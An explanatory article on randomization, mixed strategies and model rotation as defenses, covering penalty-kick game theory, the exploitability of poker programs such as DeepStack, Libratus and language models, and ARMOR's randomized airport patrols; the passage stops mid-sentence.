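# Randomization, model rotation and mixed strategies as defenses for deployed agents

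## Why a predictable agent can be exploited

Randomization, as a defense, is the deliberate use of chance to keep an opponent from predicting an agent. The agent may be a person, a police force or a program. It acts repeatedly where opponents can watch it and plan around what it does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains when acting at random helps and by how much. Engineers also apply the idea outside games, for example by randomizing where a program keeps its data in memory or by replacing an AI model once attackers have learned to fool it.

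If a fixed agent makes the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up, an opponent who finds the mistake once can exploit it repeatedly. The problem is worse for software agents, because thousands of copies may share the mistake and an attacker can practice on one copy in private before attacking the others.

### A worked example: the penalty kick

In a soccer penalty, one player shoots from 11 meters with only the goalkeeper defending. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) analyzes 1,417 penalties from professional matches between September 1995 and June 2000, mostly in the Italian, Spanish and English leagues. It treats each penalty as a game in which the kicker aims at his natural side or the other side, and the goalkeeper dives to one of the same two sides. Players strike the ball with the inside of the foot, so a right-footed kicker's natural side is his own left.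 Kicks down the middle count as kicks to the natural side because professionals told Palacios-Huerta that they find the two equally natural. He reports that the ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal line, too little time for the goalkeeper to see the kick and then move, so both players have to choose at the same time.

The kickers scored at these rates, in percent:

| | Goalkeeper dives to the non-natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the natural side |
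|---|---|---|
| Kick to the non-natural side | 58.30 | 94.97 |
| Kick to the natural side | 92.91 | 69.92 |

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. Suppose the kicker always shoots to his natural side, where he scores 70 percent of the time even when the goalkeeper guesses right. If the goalkeeper knows this, his best response is to dive there every time, which holds the kicker to 70 percent. The kicker's best response is then to shoot to the other side, where he scores 95 percent of the time. When the goalkeeper switches too, the rate drops to 58 percent, and the kicker does better by going back to his natural side. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player always has a reason to switch.

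The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks among actions with fixed probabilities instead of always taking the same one. Let the kicker aim at the non-natural side with probability $q$. His scoring rate against a dive to the non-natural side is

$$58.30\,q + 92.91\,(1-q)$$

and against a dive to the natural side it is

$$94.97\,q + 69.92\,(1-q).$$

Raising $q$ lowers the upper expression and raises the lower one. A goalkeeper who knows $q$ will pick the dive that gives the kicker the lower chance of scoring, so the kicker does best when the two expressions are equal. That happens when $59.66\,q = 22.99$, or $q \approx 0.385$. At this mix he scores 79.6 percent of the time whichever way the goalkeeper dives, so the goalkeeper gains nothing from knowing the mix.

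By the same calculation, the goalkeeper should dive to the non-natural side 42.0 percent of the time, and the kicker then scores 79.6 percent of the time with either shot. Together, the two mixes form a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing theirs alone. Both calculations give the same scoring rate because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem. By this theorem, every two-player game with finitely many choices, in which one side wins what the other loses, has a single value that one player can guarantee on average and the other can keep him from exceeding.

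That value gives a yardstick for every other way of playing. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much worse than its equilibrium value it does against an opponent who plays the best response to it. From the scoring rates above, one can work it out for several kickers:

| How the kicker chooses | Scoring rate against the best response (%) | Exploitability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 38.5% non-natural, a fresh draw each time | 79.6 | 0 |
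| Half and half, a fresh draw each time | 75.6 | 4.0 |
| Always natural | 69.9 | 9.7 |
| 38.5% non-natural, in an order the goalkeeper knows | 65.4 | 14.1 |
| Always non-natural | 58.3 | 21.3 |

The kicker who flips a coin is completely random but still loses four points, because he kicks to his weaker side too often and the goalkeeper can favor that side. A kicker who uses the right proportions but follows a sequence the goalkeeper has worked out does worse than if he had never varied, because the goalkeeper now also anticipates his kicks to the weaker side. The right proportions help only if the goalkeeper can't tell where each kick is going until the ball has been struck.

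### How professionals play it

Real players come close to the equilibrium mix. The 22 kickers in Palacios-Huerta's data who had each taken at least 30 penalties went to the non-natural side 39.98 percent of the time, and the equilibrium rate is 38.54 percent. The 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30 went there 42.31 percent of the time, and their equilibrium rate is 41.99 percent. On the pooled scoring rates, a goalkeeper who knew the kickers' average mix could have used it to lower the scoring rate by only about half a percentage point.

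Equilibrium also implies that a player should do equally well with either choice, since otherwise he should use the better one more. The kickers scored 81 percent of the time on one side and 83 percent on the other. Testing the 42 players individually, Palacios-Huerta rejected equal success rates for three at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce about two. He argues that his tests have substantial power, but they seem fairly weak for a single player. One kicker with 40 penalties scored 93 percent on one side and 69 percent on the other, and even that gap was not significant at the 5 percent level.

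The order of the choices matters as much as the proportions, as the kicker with the known sequence shows. Palacios-Huerta found that the order also matched the theory, since a player's choice did not depend on his own earlier choices, his opponents' earlier choices or the results of earlier kicks. This is unusual, because people in laboratory experiments tend to switch too often when they try to be random, and so did the professional tennis players whose serves Walker and Wooders had studied two years earlier.

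*Game Plan* (Tuyls et al., 2020) repeated the comparison on 12,399 kicks from 2011 to 2017 and found that neither side could have gained more than 0.4 percentage points by changing its play. The paper also grouped Premier League players by playing style and found a looser fit. The groups kicked in much the same way, although their scoring rates implied somewhat different equilibrium mixes, and in one group a player could have gained up to 5.2 points by changing their play. That group had only 73 shots, so its figure may be mostly noise, but individual players can still be out of equilibrium when the average matches it.

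Opponents look for such individuals. Palacios-Huerta cites interviews with professionals from the 1960s to the 1990s who kept dossiers on the players they faced. According to LSE's *Improving the odds of winning in professional football*, the English and Dutch national teams consulted his work during the 2010 World Cup. In Fox Sports' *The Art Of Penalty Shootouts* (2026), former United States goalkeeper Brad Guzan describes going into a shootout with a list of the takers' names and tendencies.

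The best-known list is probably the one on England goalkeeper Jordan Pickford's water bottle at the 2024 European Championship. Its instruction for the first Swiss taker, Manuel Akanji, was to dive left; Pickford did, and saved the kick. The save is weaker evidence than it looks. *Stop Guessing* (Bransen, Janssen and Davis, 2025) notes that nobody outside the team knows how the list was made, and the German broadcaster DW (2024) called the shot imprecise. Even if both players randomize exactly at the equilibrium rates, the goalkeeper picks the right side 52 percent of the time.

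### Where the guarantee stops

The kicker is guaranteed his 79.6 percent even if he publicly announces his mix, but this guarantee depends on conditions that many contests outside soccer do not meet.

This guarantee holds in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' interests are exactly opposed. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may protect nobody. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they collide if one follows the "left" equilibrium and the other follows the "right" one. With three or more players, two of them can change strategies together, which the definition of equilibrium does not rule out. Computer security is rarely strictly zero-sum (a thief may gain far less from a break-in than the owner loses), so the penalty-kick calculation usually gives a defender only an approximation.

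The guarantee also holds only on average. In a thousand penalties the kicker can expect to score about 796 times, but whatever probabilities the kicker chooses, the goalkeeper may go the right way and save any one of them. That is tolerable in a sport where every goal counts the same, but much less so for a defender whom a single successful attack would ruin.

Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of weak opponents. A kicker who uses the equilibrium mix scores 79.6 percent of the time against any goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper always dives to the natural side, a kicker who notices could score 95 percent by always shooting the other way, a gain of more than 15 points. But that makes the kicker predictable too, and if the goalkeeper is setting a trap and switches sides, the kicker's scoring rate falls to 58 percent. Designers of poker programs face the same choice between playing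 safe and exploiting an opponent, on a far larger scale.

The model of the game must also include everything the opponent can do. Palacios-Huerta assumes that goalkeepers choose a side before they see the kick, but Bransen and colleagues studied 7,872 penalties and found that this is often false. Goalkeepers delayed their dive to read the kicker in 38.5 percent of the roughly 4,000 kicks for which their timing was recorded, and kickers waited for the goalkeeper to commit in 20.6 percent of all kicks. When they added these options to the game, play no longer closely matched theory. Goalkeepers should have dived late 87 percent of the time, more than twice as often as they did. Kickers should never have decided in advance to shoot down the middle, but they did so on 11.5 percent of kicks.

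Bransen and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to ability, which seems plausible, since some goalkeepers can't wait and still reach the corner, and some kickers can't change their aim mid-stride. This also means that the equilibrium of the two-choice game reflects the model at least as much as the sport. Tuyls and colleagues saw the same dependence on the model when they counted the center as a separate choice. In equilibrium, kickers would have aimed there 11.6 percent of the time, but they did so only 6.1 percent of the time, and play as a whole was further from equilibrium than in the two-choice game.

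Finally, a mixed strategy requires both choosing good probabilities and acting on them. These are separate skills, and Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that language models were weak at both.

### What a defender can vary

A kicker can vary only his actions, but the owner of a software agent can also vary the system's internals and the model itself. It helps to consider these three separately.

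A defender can vary the action, as the penalty kicker does, or as police do when they draw lots for where to put a checkpoint. A defender can also vary the internals without changing the behavior. For example, an operating system can load a program at different memory addresses each time it starts. Honest users notice nothing, but an attack that depends on the old addresses fails. Varying the model means replacing whatever makes the decisions, or drawing from a pool of models so that none is in use for long, a practice called *model rotation*.

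These defenses work in different ways. A penalty kicker who randomizes at equilibrium can't be exploited even by a goalkeeper who knows the probabilities, as long as the goalkeeper can't predict the next kick. Randomizing memory addresses helps only while the attacker can't find out the new ones. Switching models helps only if the new model lacks the old one's weakness, and if both have it, keeping the switch secret doesn't help.

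In security research, a *moving-target defense* keeps changing some property of a system that attackers need to know. Shuffling addresses is a typical example. Defenders don't need to solve for an equilibrium to use one, because the aim is only to make what an attacker has learned go out of date.

Whether that works depends on the attacker. An *adaptive opponent* knows or learns how the defense works and designs the attack for it. The goalkeeper in the exploitability table is an extreme case, because he knows the kicker's rule perfectly and always plays the best response. Most real opponents know less, but they can learn. A defender who tests a new defense only with attacks written before it existed will usually overestimate how well it works, because those attacks were not designed for it.

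So the first question about any such defense is what it hides and whether the opponent can discover it by watching or guessing. The kicker, for example, hides the result of one random draw for about a second.

The number of tries the opponent gets matters just as much. A goalkeeper gets one dive per kick, but someone who can probe a server all night without penalty is in a much better position. If each independent try has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred tries give a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

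The alternatives may also share a weakness. In the data of Bransen and colleagues, kicks to either corner scored 78.5 percent of the time against a goalkeeper who dived late, so the kicker gained nothing by switching corners. Similarly, if two models fail on the same input, choosing between them at random won't stop an attacker who has found that input.

Variation also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Against a goalkeeper who hasn't studied him and picks a side by coin flip, a kicker who carefully mixes his shots scores 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent if he always shoots to his natural side. He gives up those 1.8 percentage points for protection against a better-informed goalkeeper. A software owner may give up accuracy or speed, or spend more to run several models, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a better-informed opponent is.

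## Poker programs: safe play against profitable play

Two-player poker, like the penalty kick, is a zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy protects whoever plays it. The kicker's strategy is a single probability, but a poker strategy has one for every action in every situation that can arise, and the version researchers study most has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. That size makes an equilibrium hard to compute, though programmers have spent decades trying to get close to one. Like the kicker, they also have to choose between playing safe and exploiting weak opponents.

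That version is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. "Heads-up" means two people play. Each gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up over the later rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the pot, which holds all the chips bet so far), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. *Limit* hold'em fixes the size of every bet, while *no-limit* lets a player bet any amount up to all of his chips.

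### Why a program has to bluff

Kuhn poker shows why. Two players each put one chip into the pot and get one card from a deck of three: a jack, a queen and a king. Either may bet one more chip, and the other must then call by matching it or fold. Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks (declines to bet), and the second player bets. Calling costs the first player one chip. He wins the three chips already in the pot if the second player has the jack, and loses his chip if the second player has the king.

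If the second player bets only with the king, the first player can fold every time, and the king earns nothing extra. If the second player bets with every jack as well, half of his bets are bluffs, and each call gains a chip on average. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, list the equilibrium strategies of the game, and in all of them the second player bets every king and one jack in three. One bet in four is then a bluff, so a call with the queen is worth

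$$\tfrac14\cdot 3-\tfrac34\cdot 1=0.$$

The first player gains nothing by learning this rule, just as the goalkeeper gains nothing by learning the kicker's mix. The bluffs only break even, but they make the king more profitable because the first player must sometimes call.

Hold'em works the same way with many more hands. At equilibrium, a player has to make large bets with both strong and weak hands, in proportions that leave the opponent with no good reply. This randomness is necessary because cards are hidden. In chess, where both players see everything, a best strategy without randomness always exists, as Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*.

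### Learning from regret

Most strong programs find their probabilities with *counterfactual regret minimization*, a kind of self-play that Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe in *OpenHoldem*. The program starts with random play on both sides. In each round of practice it goes through the game, and at every decision it compares what each action would have earned with what its current mix earned. The difference is the *regret* for not having taken that action:

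$$r^t(a)=v^t(a)-v^t.$$

Here $v^t(a)$ is the value of action $a$ in round $t$, and $v^t$ is the value of the mix. These values are called "counterfactual" because the program weights them by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this decision if the program always chose the actions that lead to it.

The program then adds up the regrets from all rounds so far, and in the next round plays each action in proportion to its positive total:

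$$\sigma^{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R^T(a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R^T(b),0)},\qquad R^T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^t(a).$$

If the totals are −10 for folding, 20 for calling and 60 for raising, the program calls a quarter of the time, raises three quarters of the time and never folds. If no total is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, though the strategy in any single round may be poor. The number of rounds needed to guarantee a given maximum error grows with the inverse square of that error, so halving the error can take four times as many rounds.

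### Measuring a poker player

Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. Before seeing any cards, one player must bet the big blind and the other a small blind of half that size. The players swap roles after every hand, so someone who always folds loses 1,000 and 500 in turn, an average of 750 mbb/g. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professionals consider a win rate of 50 mbb/g sizable.

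Researchers measure exploitability in the same unit. They can compute it exactly for limit hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, though this takes great effort. Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved this game. Their program, Cepheus, is so close to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent would win less than 1 mbb/g from it. Its strategy took more than 900 processor-years to compute and fills 11 terabytes (Lisý and Bowling, 2016, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*).

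Nobody can do this for no-limit hold'em. Until 2016 the leading programs instead solved a smaller game, an *abstraction* that grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. During a match, the program looked up the nearest situation in the smaller game and played the solution for it. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs finished within 24 mbb/g of one another in their one-on-one matches, so they looked about equally good, but nobody knew how they would do against an opponent who had worked out their weaknesses.

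### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling found out with an attack that they call *local best response*. The attacker has full access to the program's strategy, meaning the probability of every action with every possible hand, but can't see its cards. A hand then goes like this:

1. The attacker begins by treating all private hands that don't conflict with his own cards as equally likely. There are 1,326 two-card hands in all.
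2. Each time the program acts, he multiplies the likelihood of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, and rescales so that the total is 1. A bet that the program makes mostly with strong cards shifts the weight toward them.
3. On his own turn he computes his chance $q$ of having the better hand at the end. With $P$ chips in the pot and $c$ chips to pay, calling is worth $qP-(1-q)c$.
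4. For a bet of $b$ more chips, he uses the program's strategy to find the probability $f$ that it folds, and his chance $q'$ of winning against the hands that stay in. The bet is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\left[q'(P+b)-(1-q')(c+b)\right].$$

5. He takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is positive.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the attacker faces no bet, and he has a 30 percent chance of winning. Checking is worth 30 chips. If the program would fold 60 percent of the time to a bet of 100, and the attacker would win only 10 percent of the time when called, betting is worth $60+0.4\,(20-90)=32$ chips. The attacker knows that bluffing is slightly better than checking because he knows how often the program folds.

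The attack is deliberately simple. It looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets again afterwards. But since the attacker is playing legal poker, he can't win more than a perfect best response would, so his winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. In mbb/g, he won:

| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker's best result with bets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperborean (2013) | 1,048 | 5,062 |
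| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 3,302 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

The last two rows come from Moravčík and colleagues, who ran the same attack. Every competition program lost at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand, and all of them lost even to an attacker who never bet. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition but lost more to this attack, so match results were a poor guide to safety.

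These programs randomized, but they had found good probabilities for smaller games than the one they were playing. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the losses to the grouping of hands, since the attacker did nearly as well when limited to bet sizes that the small games included. But a program that kept every card distinct still lost 2,403 mbb/g when the attacker used bet sizes outside its small game, which included only one besides all-in.

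These losses are calculated for an opponent who knows the program's whole strategy. No opponent at a real table does, so the losses are far larger than a human could inflict in an evening. The assumption is much more plausible for software that an attacker can copy and query freely.

### Search during play

DeepStack, from a team at the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, solves the rest of the hand afresh each time it has to act, using the actual cards and bets instead of a stored strategy. To do this safely, it keeps track of the probability that its earlier decisions would have led to this point with each hand it might hold. It also carries forward a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand. Any new plan that respects those limits leaves DeepStack no easier to exploit than before.

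Solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth at that point. The researchers trained the network on about 11 million random poker situations they had already solved. Moravčík and colleagues prove that the method gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium if the estimates are accurate enough and the program has enough time. The version that played people considered only a few bet sizes to answer within five seconds, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

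As the table shows, local best response lost to DeepStack at every setting. This is encouraging, but a program can beat one attacker and still have a weakness that another would find. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested local best response against a player who acts at random in a reduced form of hold'em, and it won only 65 percent of what a perfect opponent could. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) won 99 percent. But against a player who always calls, local best response won 99 percent and the trained attacker won 69 percent.

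DeepStack also played 33 professionals in late 2016. Over 44,852 hands it won 486 mbb/g, after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Its strategy was fixed in that the same situation always produced the same probabilities, though the resulting action varied. But 3,000 hands is little time to study an opponent, and most of the players stopped well before that.

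### Libratus and the overnight repairs

A better test of what determined opponents could learn came in January 2017, when Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played four specialists in heads-up no-limit for 20 days. The specialists played 30,000 hands each, 120,000 in total, and compared notes in the evenings. Two years earlier, a team of professionals had beaten Claudico, a program built on abstraction, by 91 mbb/g. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g, according to *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018).

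Libratus used a precomputed strategy in the early betting rounds and, like DeepStack, solved the rest of the hand during play. This left the early rounds open to the old trick of betting amounts the precomputed strategy didn't cover. If it covered bets of half the pot and the whole pot, for example, an opponent could bet an amount in between and see whether the program responded badly. The four professionals looked for such amounts. Each night, Libratus's computers selected the bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any size in the strategy, and worked out proper responses to them for the following days.

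A mixed strategy hides the next action, but randomization alone can't stop an opponent from repeatedly exploiting a flaw in the strategy itself. Libratus used its opponents' play to find such flaws and then repaired them. It did not try to exploit the humans' own mistakes, so the repairs moved it closer to equilibrium without opening new weaknesses.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus needed over 15 million core-hours of computing (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour).

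### Six players and no guarantee

Equilibrium play loses its guarantee with more than two players, but Brown and Sandholm used the same approach for their next program, Pluribus. Pluribus learned a basic strategy for six-player no-limit hold'em through regret-based self-play and refined it by searching during each hand. The search allowed for opponents who might fold, call or raise more often than the basic strategy would.

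*Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus won 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25, over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. Its basic strategy took only 12,400 core-hours to compute. The result is good evidence that the method works at a normal poker table, but it isn't a guarantee. Five opponents who secretly cooperated could probably do much better against it, although the rules forbid that.

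### What safe play gives up

All of these programs aim not to lose. How much more they could win depends on the kind of mistakes the opponent makes. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish two kinds. A *value mistake* is an action that loses chips against a perfect opponent, such as folding the best possible hand. A *frequency mistake* is playing an action from the equilibrium mix too often or too rarely. An equilibrium player automatically profits from value mistakes but gains nothing from frequency mistakes.

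One of the Kuhn poker test opponents in *AlphaExploitem*, the "nit", bets and calls only with the king. Another, the "maniac", bluffs with every jack. Both err only in how often they bet or call. The equilibrium strategy that the paper uses earns exactly nothing from either, while the best counter-strategy would earn a quarter of a chip per hand. The nit and the maniac are counterexamples to the claim in *PokerBench* (2025), a set of solved hands for training language models, that equilibrium play is enough to beat any imperfect strategy.

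Rock-paper-scissors makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let a win pay 1 and a loss cost 1. The equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which earns 0 against everybody. Now take an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper beats this opponent half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 per round. A player who moves a share $w$ of his uniform play to paper therefore earns

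$$0.25\,w$$

per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, he loses $w$ per round. He is risking four times what he stands to gain, and the rock habit may have been bait.

### Limiting the risk

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling offered a way to win more for the same risk. Their method, the *restricted Nash response*, starts with a model of the opponent, for example one built from past hands. They set up a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability $p$ and may otherwise play anything. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game exploits the model but has to stay robust in case the model is wrong. A designer who trusts the model sets $p$ near 1, while setting it to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play.

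Against the rock-heavy opponent, the method's solution is to play uniformly up to $p=2/3$. From there up to $p=8/9$, it is to play rock a third of the time and paper the rest. Above $8/9$, it is to always play paper.

| Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain per round if the model is right | Worst-case loss per round |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 (the simple shift, $w=1/3$) | 0.083 | 0.333 |
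| 1/3, 2/3, 0 (restricted Nash response) | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response earns twice as much as the simple shift for the same risk. It makes room for more paper only by playing less scissors, which loses to rock, this opponent's favorite move. It still plays enough rock to punish a switch to scissors. Johanson and colleagues found that in limit hold'em, too, giving up a little of the profit from exploitation could remove much of the risk.

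Some risk remains, though, and a player who has misjudged his opponent will lose by it. *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, by Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, shows that a player can exploit an opponent and still be sure of earning at least the equilibrium value on average, provided he risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

The player keeps a running budget that starts at zero. After each round he adds what his strategy earns on average against the opponent's actual move, minus the equilibrium value. He may then choose any strategy whose exploitability is no larger than the budget. The budget uses averages because a player who counted a lucky win as a gift could end up below the equilibrium value.

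In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the player has to start with uniform play, which earns 0 against every move, so the budget never grows and safe exploitation is impossible. Suppose the rules added a fourth move that loses to the other three. An opponent who played it once would add 1 to the budget, and the player could then risk a round of pure paper. If the opponent answered with scissors, the player would be back to even. Poker is more like this second game, since people do make value mistakes. But an opponent who makes only frequency mistakes, like the nit, never adds to the budget.

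### Reading the opponent's history

AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues at Delft University of Technology published in May 2026, has no such budget and instead learns from experience when to leave safe play. It builds on AlphaHoldem, an earlier program that trained against a league of its own best past versions. The Delft team added a neural network that reads a record of all previous hands against the current opponent. They trained the new program against both a league of its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players.

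In the test, the program played Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The flawed players follow simple rules, such as raising 95 percent of the time or nearly always folding. The program had played against some of them in training, and the others were new to it. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand, and its last column averages the best possible result against each opponent.

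| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, with history | Best counter-strategy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

With access to the history, the program won more than twice as much as equilibrium play in every group. Hiding the history from the same trained program removed most of this advantage, so the program was adapting to its current opponent.

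The case for AlphaExploitem's safety is weaker. Murgoci and colleagues report that in Leduc the program came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, and they take this as a sign that it gave up little by learning to exploit others. But an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent's weaknesses. As Moravčík and colleagues point out, someone who almost always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors also ties with an equilibrium player, and is still very easy to beat. The natural test would be to compute or train a best response to AlphaExploitem, including one that fakes a weakness and then switches, but the paper doesn't include this test. All but one of the paper's flawed players keep to a fixed strategy, and the exception alternates between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what the program does. The games are also tiny, and Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that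 writing a useful set of flawed players for full hold'em may be harder.

### Language models at the table

Since 2025, researchers and journalists have also had general-purpose language models play poker. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament among nine models, but most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic math, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Such a tournament only ranks the models against one another.

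Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit poker against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program that their company sells. The best model they tested in March 2026, GPT-5.3 at a high reasoning setting, lost 160 mbb/g. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 1,362 mbb/g, about twice as much as a player who always folds. Part of GPT-5.3's loss came from misreading its own cards, whose suits it got wrong in about 2 percent of hands.

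The models also varied their play too little. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else, so an observant opponent would know that a second raise meant a very strong hand. Provost and colleagues conclude that the models are "likely highly exploitable".

*PokerSkill* shows that better instructions help a lot. Its authors, some of them experienced players, wrote a library of poker advice, and a conventional program picks out the parts that fit the current hand. The language model then chooses among a few reasonable actions. Losses to GTO Wizard AI, in mbb/g, fell by about half or more:

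| Player | Standard prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |

Li and colleagues point out that all three now lose less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot, which lost 194 mbb/g. That is an improvement in ordinary play, but Slumbot is a questionable benchmark for safety because its 2016 version lost more than 4,000 mbb/g to local best response, about twenty times Slumbot's loss to GTO Wizard AI.

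GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it gains from their value mistakes but not from their frequency mistakes. *PokerSkill* gives the models tables of how often to raise, call or fold each starting hand, but a match against GTO Wizard AI can't show whether the models follow those frequencies. Nobody has yet tested the models in these experiments against local best response or a trained attacker.

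## Airport police and air marshals: randomized patrols

Police who guard an airport against terrorists need to be unpredictable, as a penalty kicker does, because an attacker can watch them for weeks before deciding where to strike. But they have almost no attacks to learn from and can only estimate the harm each one would do, whereas researchers can test a poker program over thousands of hands with exact payoffs.

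Los Angeles International Airport serves more than 60 million passengers a year. Its police stop cars at checkpoints on the entrance roads and patrol the terminals with bomb-sniffing dogs, but they can't cover every road and terminal at once. According to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, until 2007 the police ran one checkpoint a day, which stayed in place all day and moved from road to road in a fixed, repeating sequence. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that they varied the cycle a little but never used the same road two days in a row. Anyone who saw a checkpoint on Monday therefore knew that the same road wouldn't have one on Tuesday.

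In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), a program from the University of Southern California, to choose the roads. They began using it for the dog patrols too that November, according to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues.

### Two terminals and one patrol

Suppose one patrol guards two terminals. A successful attack costs 5 at the large terminal and 2 at the small one, and any attack on the guarded terminal fails. If the patrol is at the large terminal with probability $p$, the expected loss is $5(1-p)$ from an attack there and $2p$ from an attack on the small one. An attacker who knows $p$ and wants to do the most damage picks whichever is larger. As in the penalty kick, the police do best when the two are equal:

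$$5(1-p)=2p,\qquad p=\tfrac57,\qquad \text{expected loss}=\tfrac{10}{7}\approx 1.43.$$

| How the police place the patrol | Expected loss, large terminal attacked | Expected loss, small terminal attacked | Loss against the best response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large terminal 5/7 of the time | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Always at the large terminal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always at the small terminal | 5 | 0 | 5 |

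Randomizing with the wrong weights can be worse than being predictable. A patrol that picks a terminal by fair coin does worse than one that never leaves the large terminal, because it leaves the more valuable target open half the time, and the attacker goes there. The same is true of any mix that covers the large terminal less than 60 percent of the time, which loses more than 2. A kicker who flips a coin, by contrast, still does better than one who never varies.

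The best probabilities in this example are proportional to the losses, but that isn't true in general. If there were a third terminal where an attack would cause a loss of 1, proportional coverage would guard the large terminal five eighths of the time, and an attack there would cause an average loss of 1.88. The police would do better to leave the new terminal unguarded and keep the old mix, since a successful attack on the new terminal would still cause a smaller loss than the 1.43 average under that mix.

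### Committing first

ARMOR's designers modeled the airport as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing. The police lead by fixing the probability of each possible deployment. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues justify this order of play in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* on the grounds that patrols are visible, so criminals can eventually estimate how likely they are to meet police in a given place. The attacker then picks his best target, knowing the probabilities but not where the patrol will be that day.

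In a zero-sum game like the two-terminal example, committing first changes nothing, and the police would choose the same mix if both sides moved at once. But the interests of police and terrorists aren't exactly opposed. A terrorist who fails may still value the publicity, for example. In such games the leader can gain by committing. Pita and colleagues illustrate this with a small game (the leader's payoff comes first):

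| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which gives her a better result whatever the follower does. The follower answers with C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip between A and B, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D and the leader averages 3.5. The leader can get close to 3.67 by playing A slightly less than two thirds of the time. Above two thirds, the follower would switch to C.

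This gain depends on the follower responding as expected. If he misjudged the coin and played C, the leader would average only 1.5, less than without the commitment.

For each target, ARMOR needs four numbers: what the police and the attacker each get from an attack if the target is covered, and what each gets if it isn't. If the police cover target $t$ with probability $c_t$, attacking it is worth

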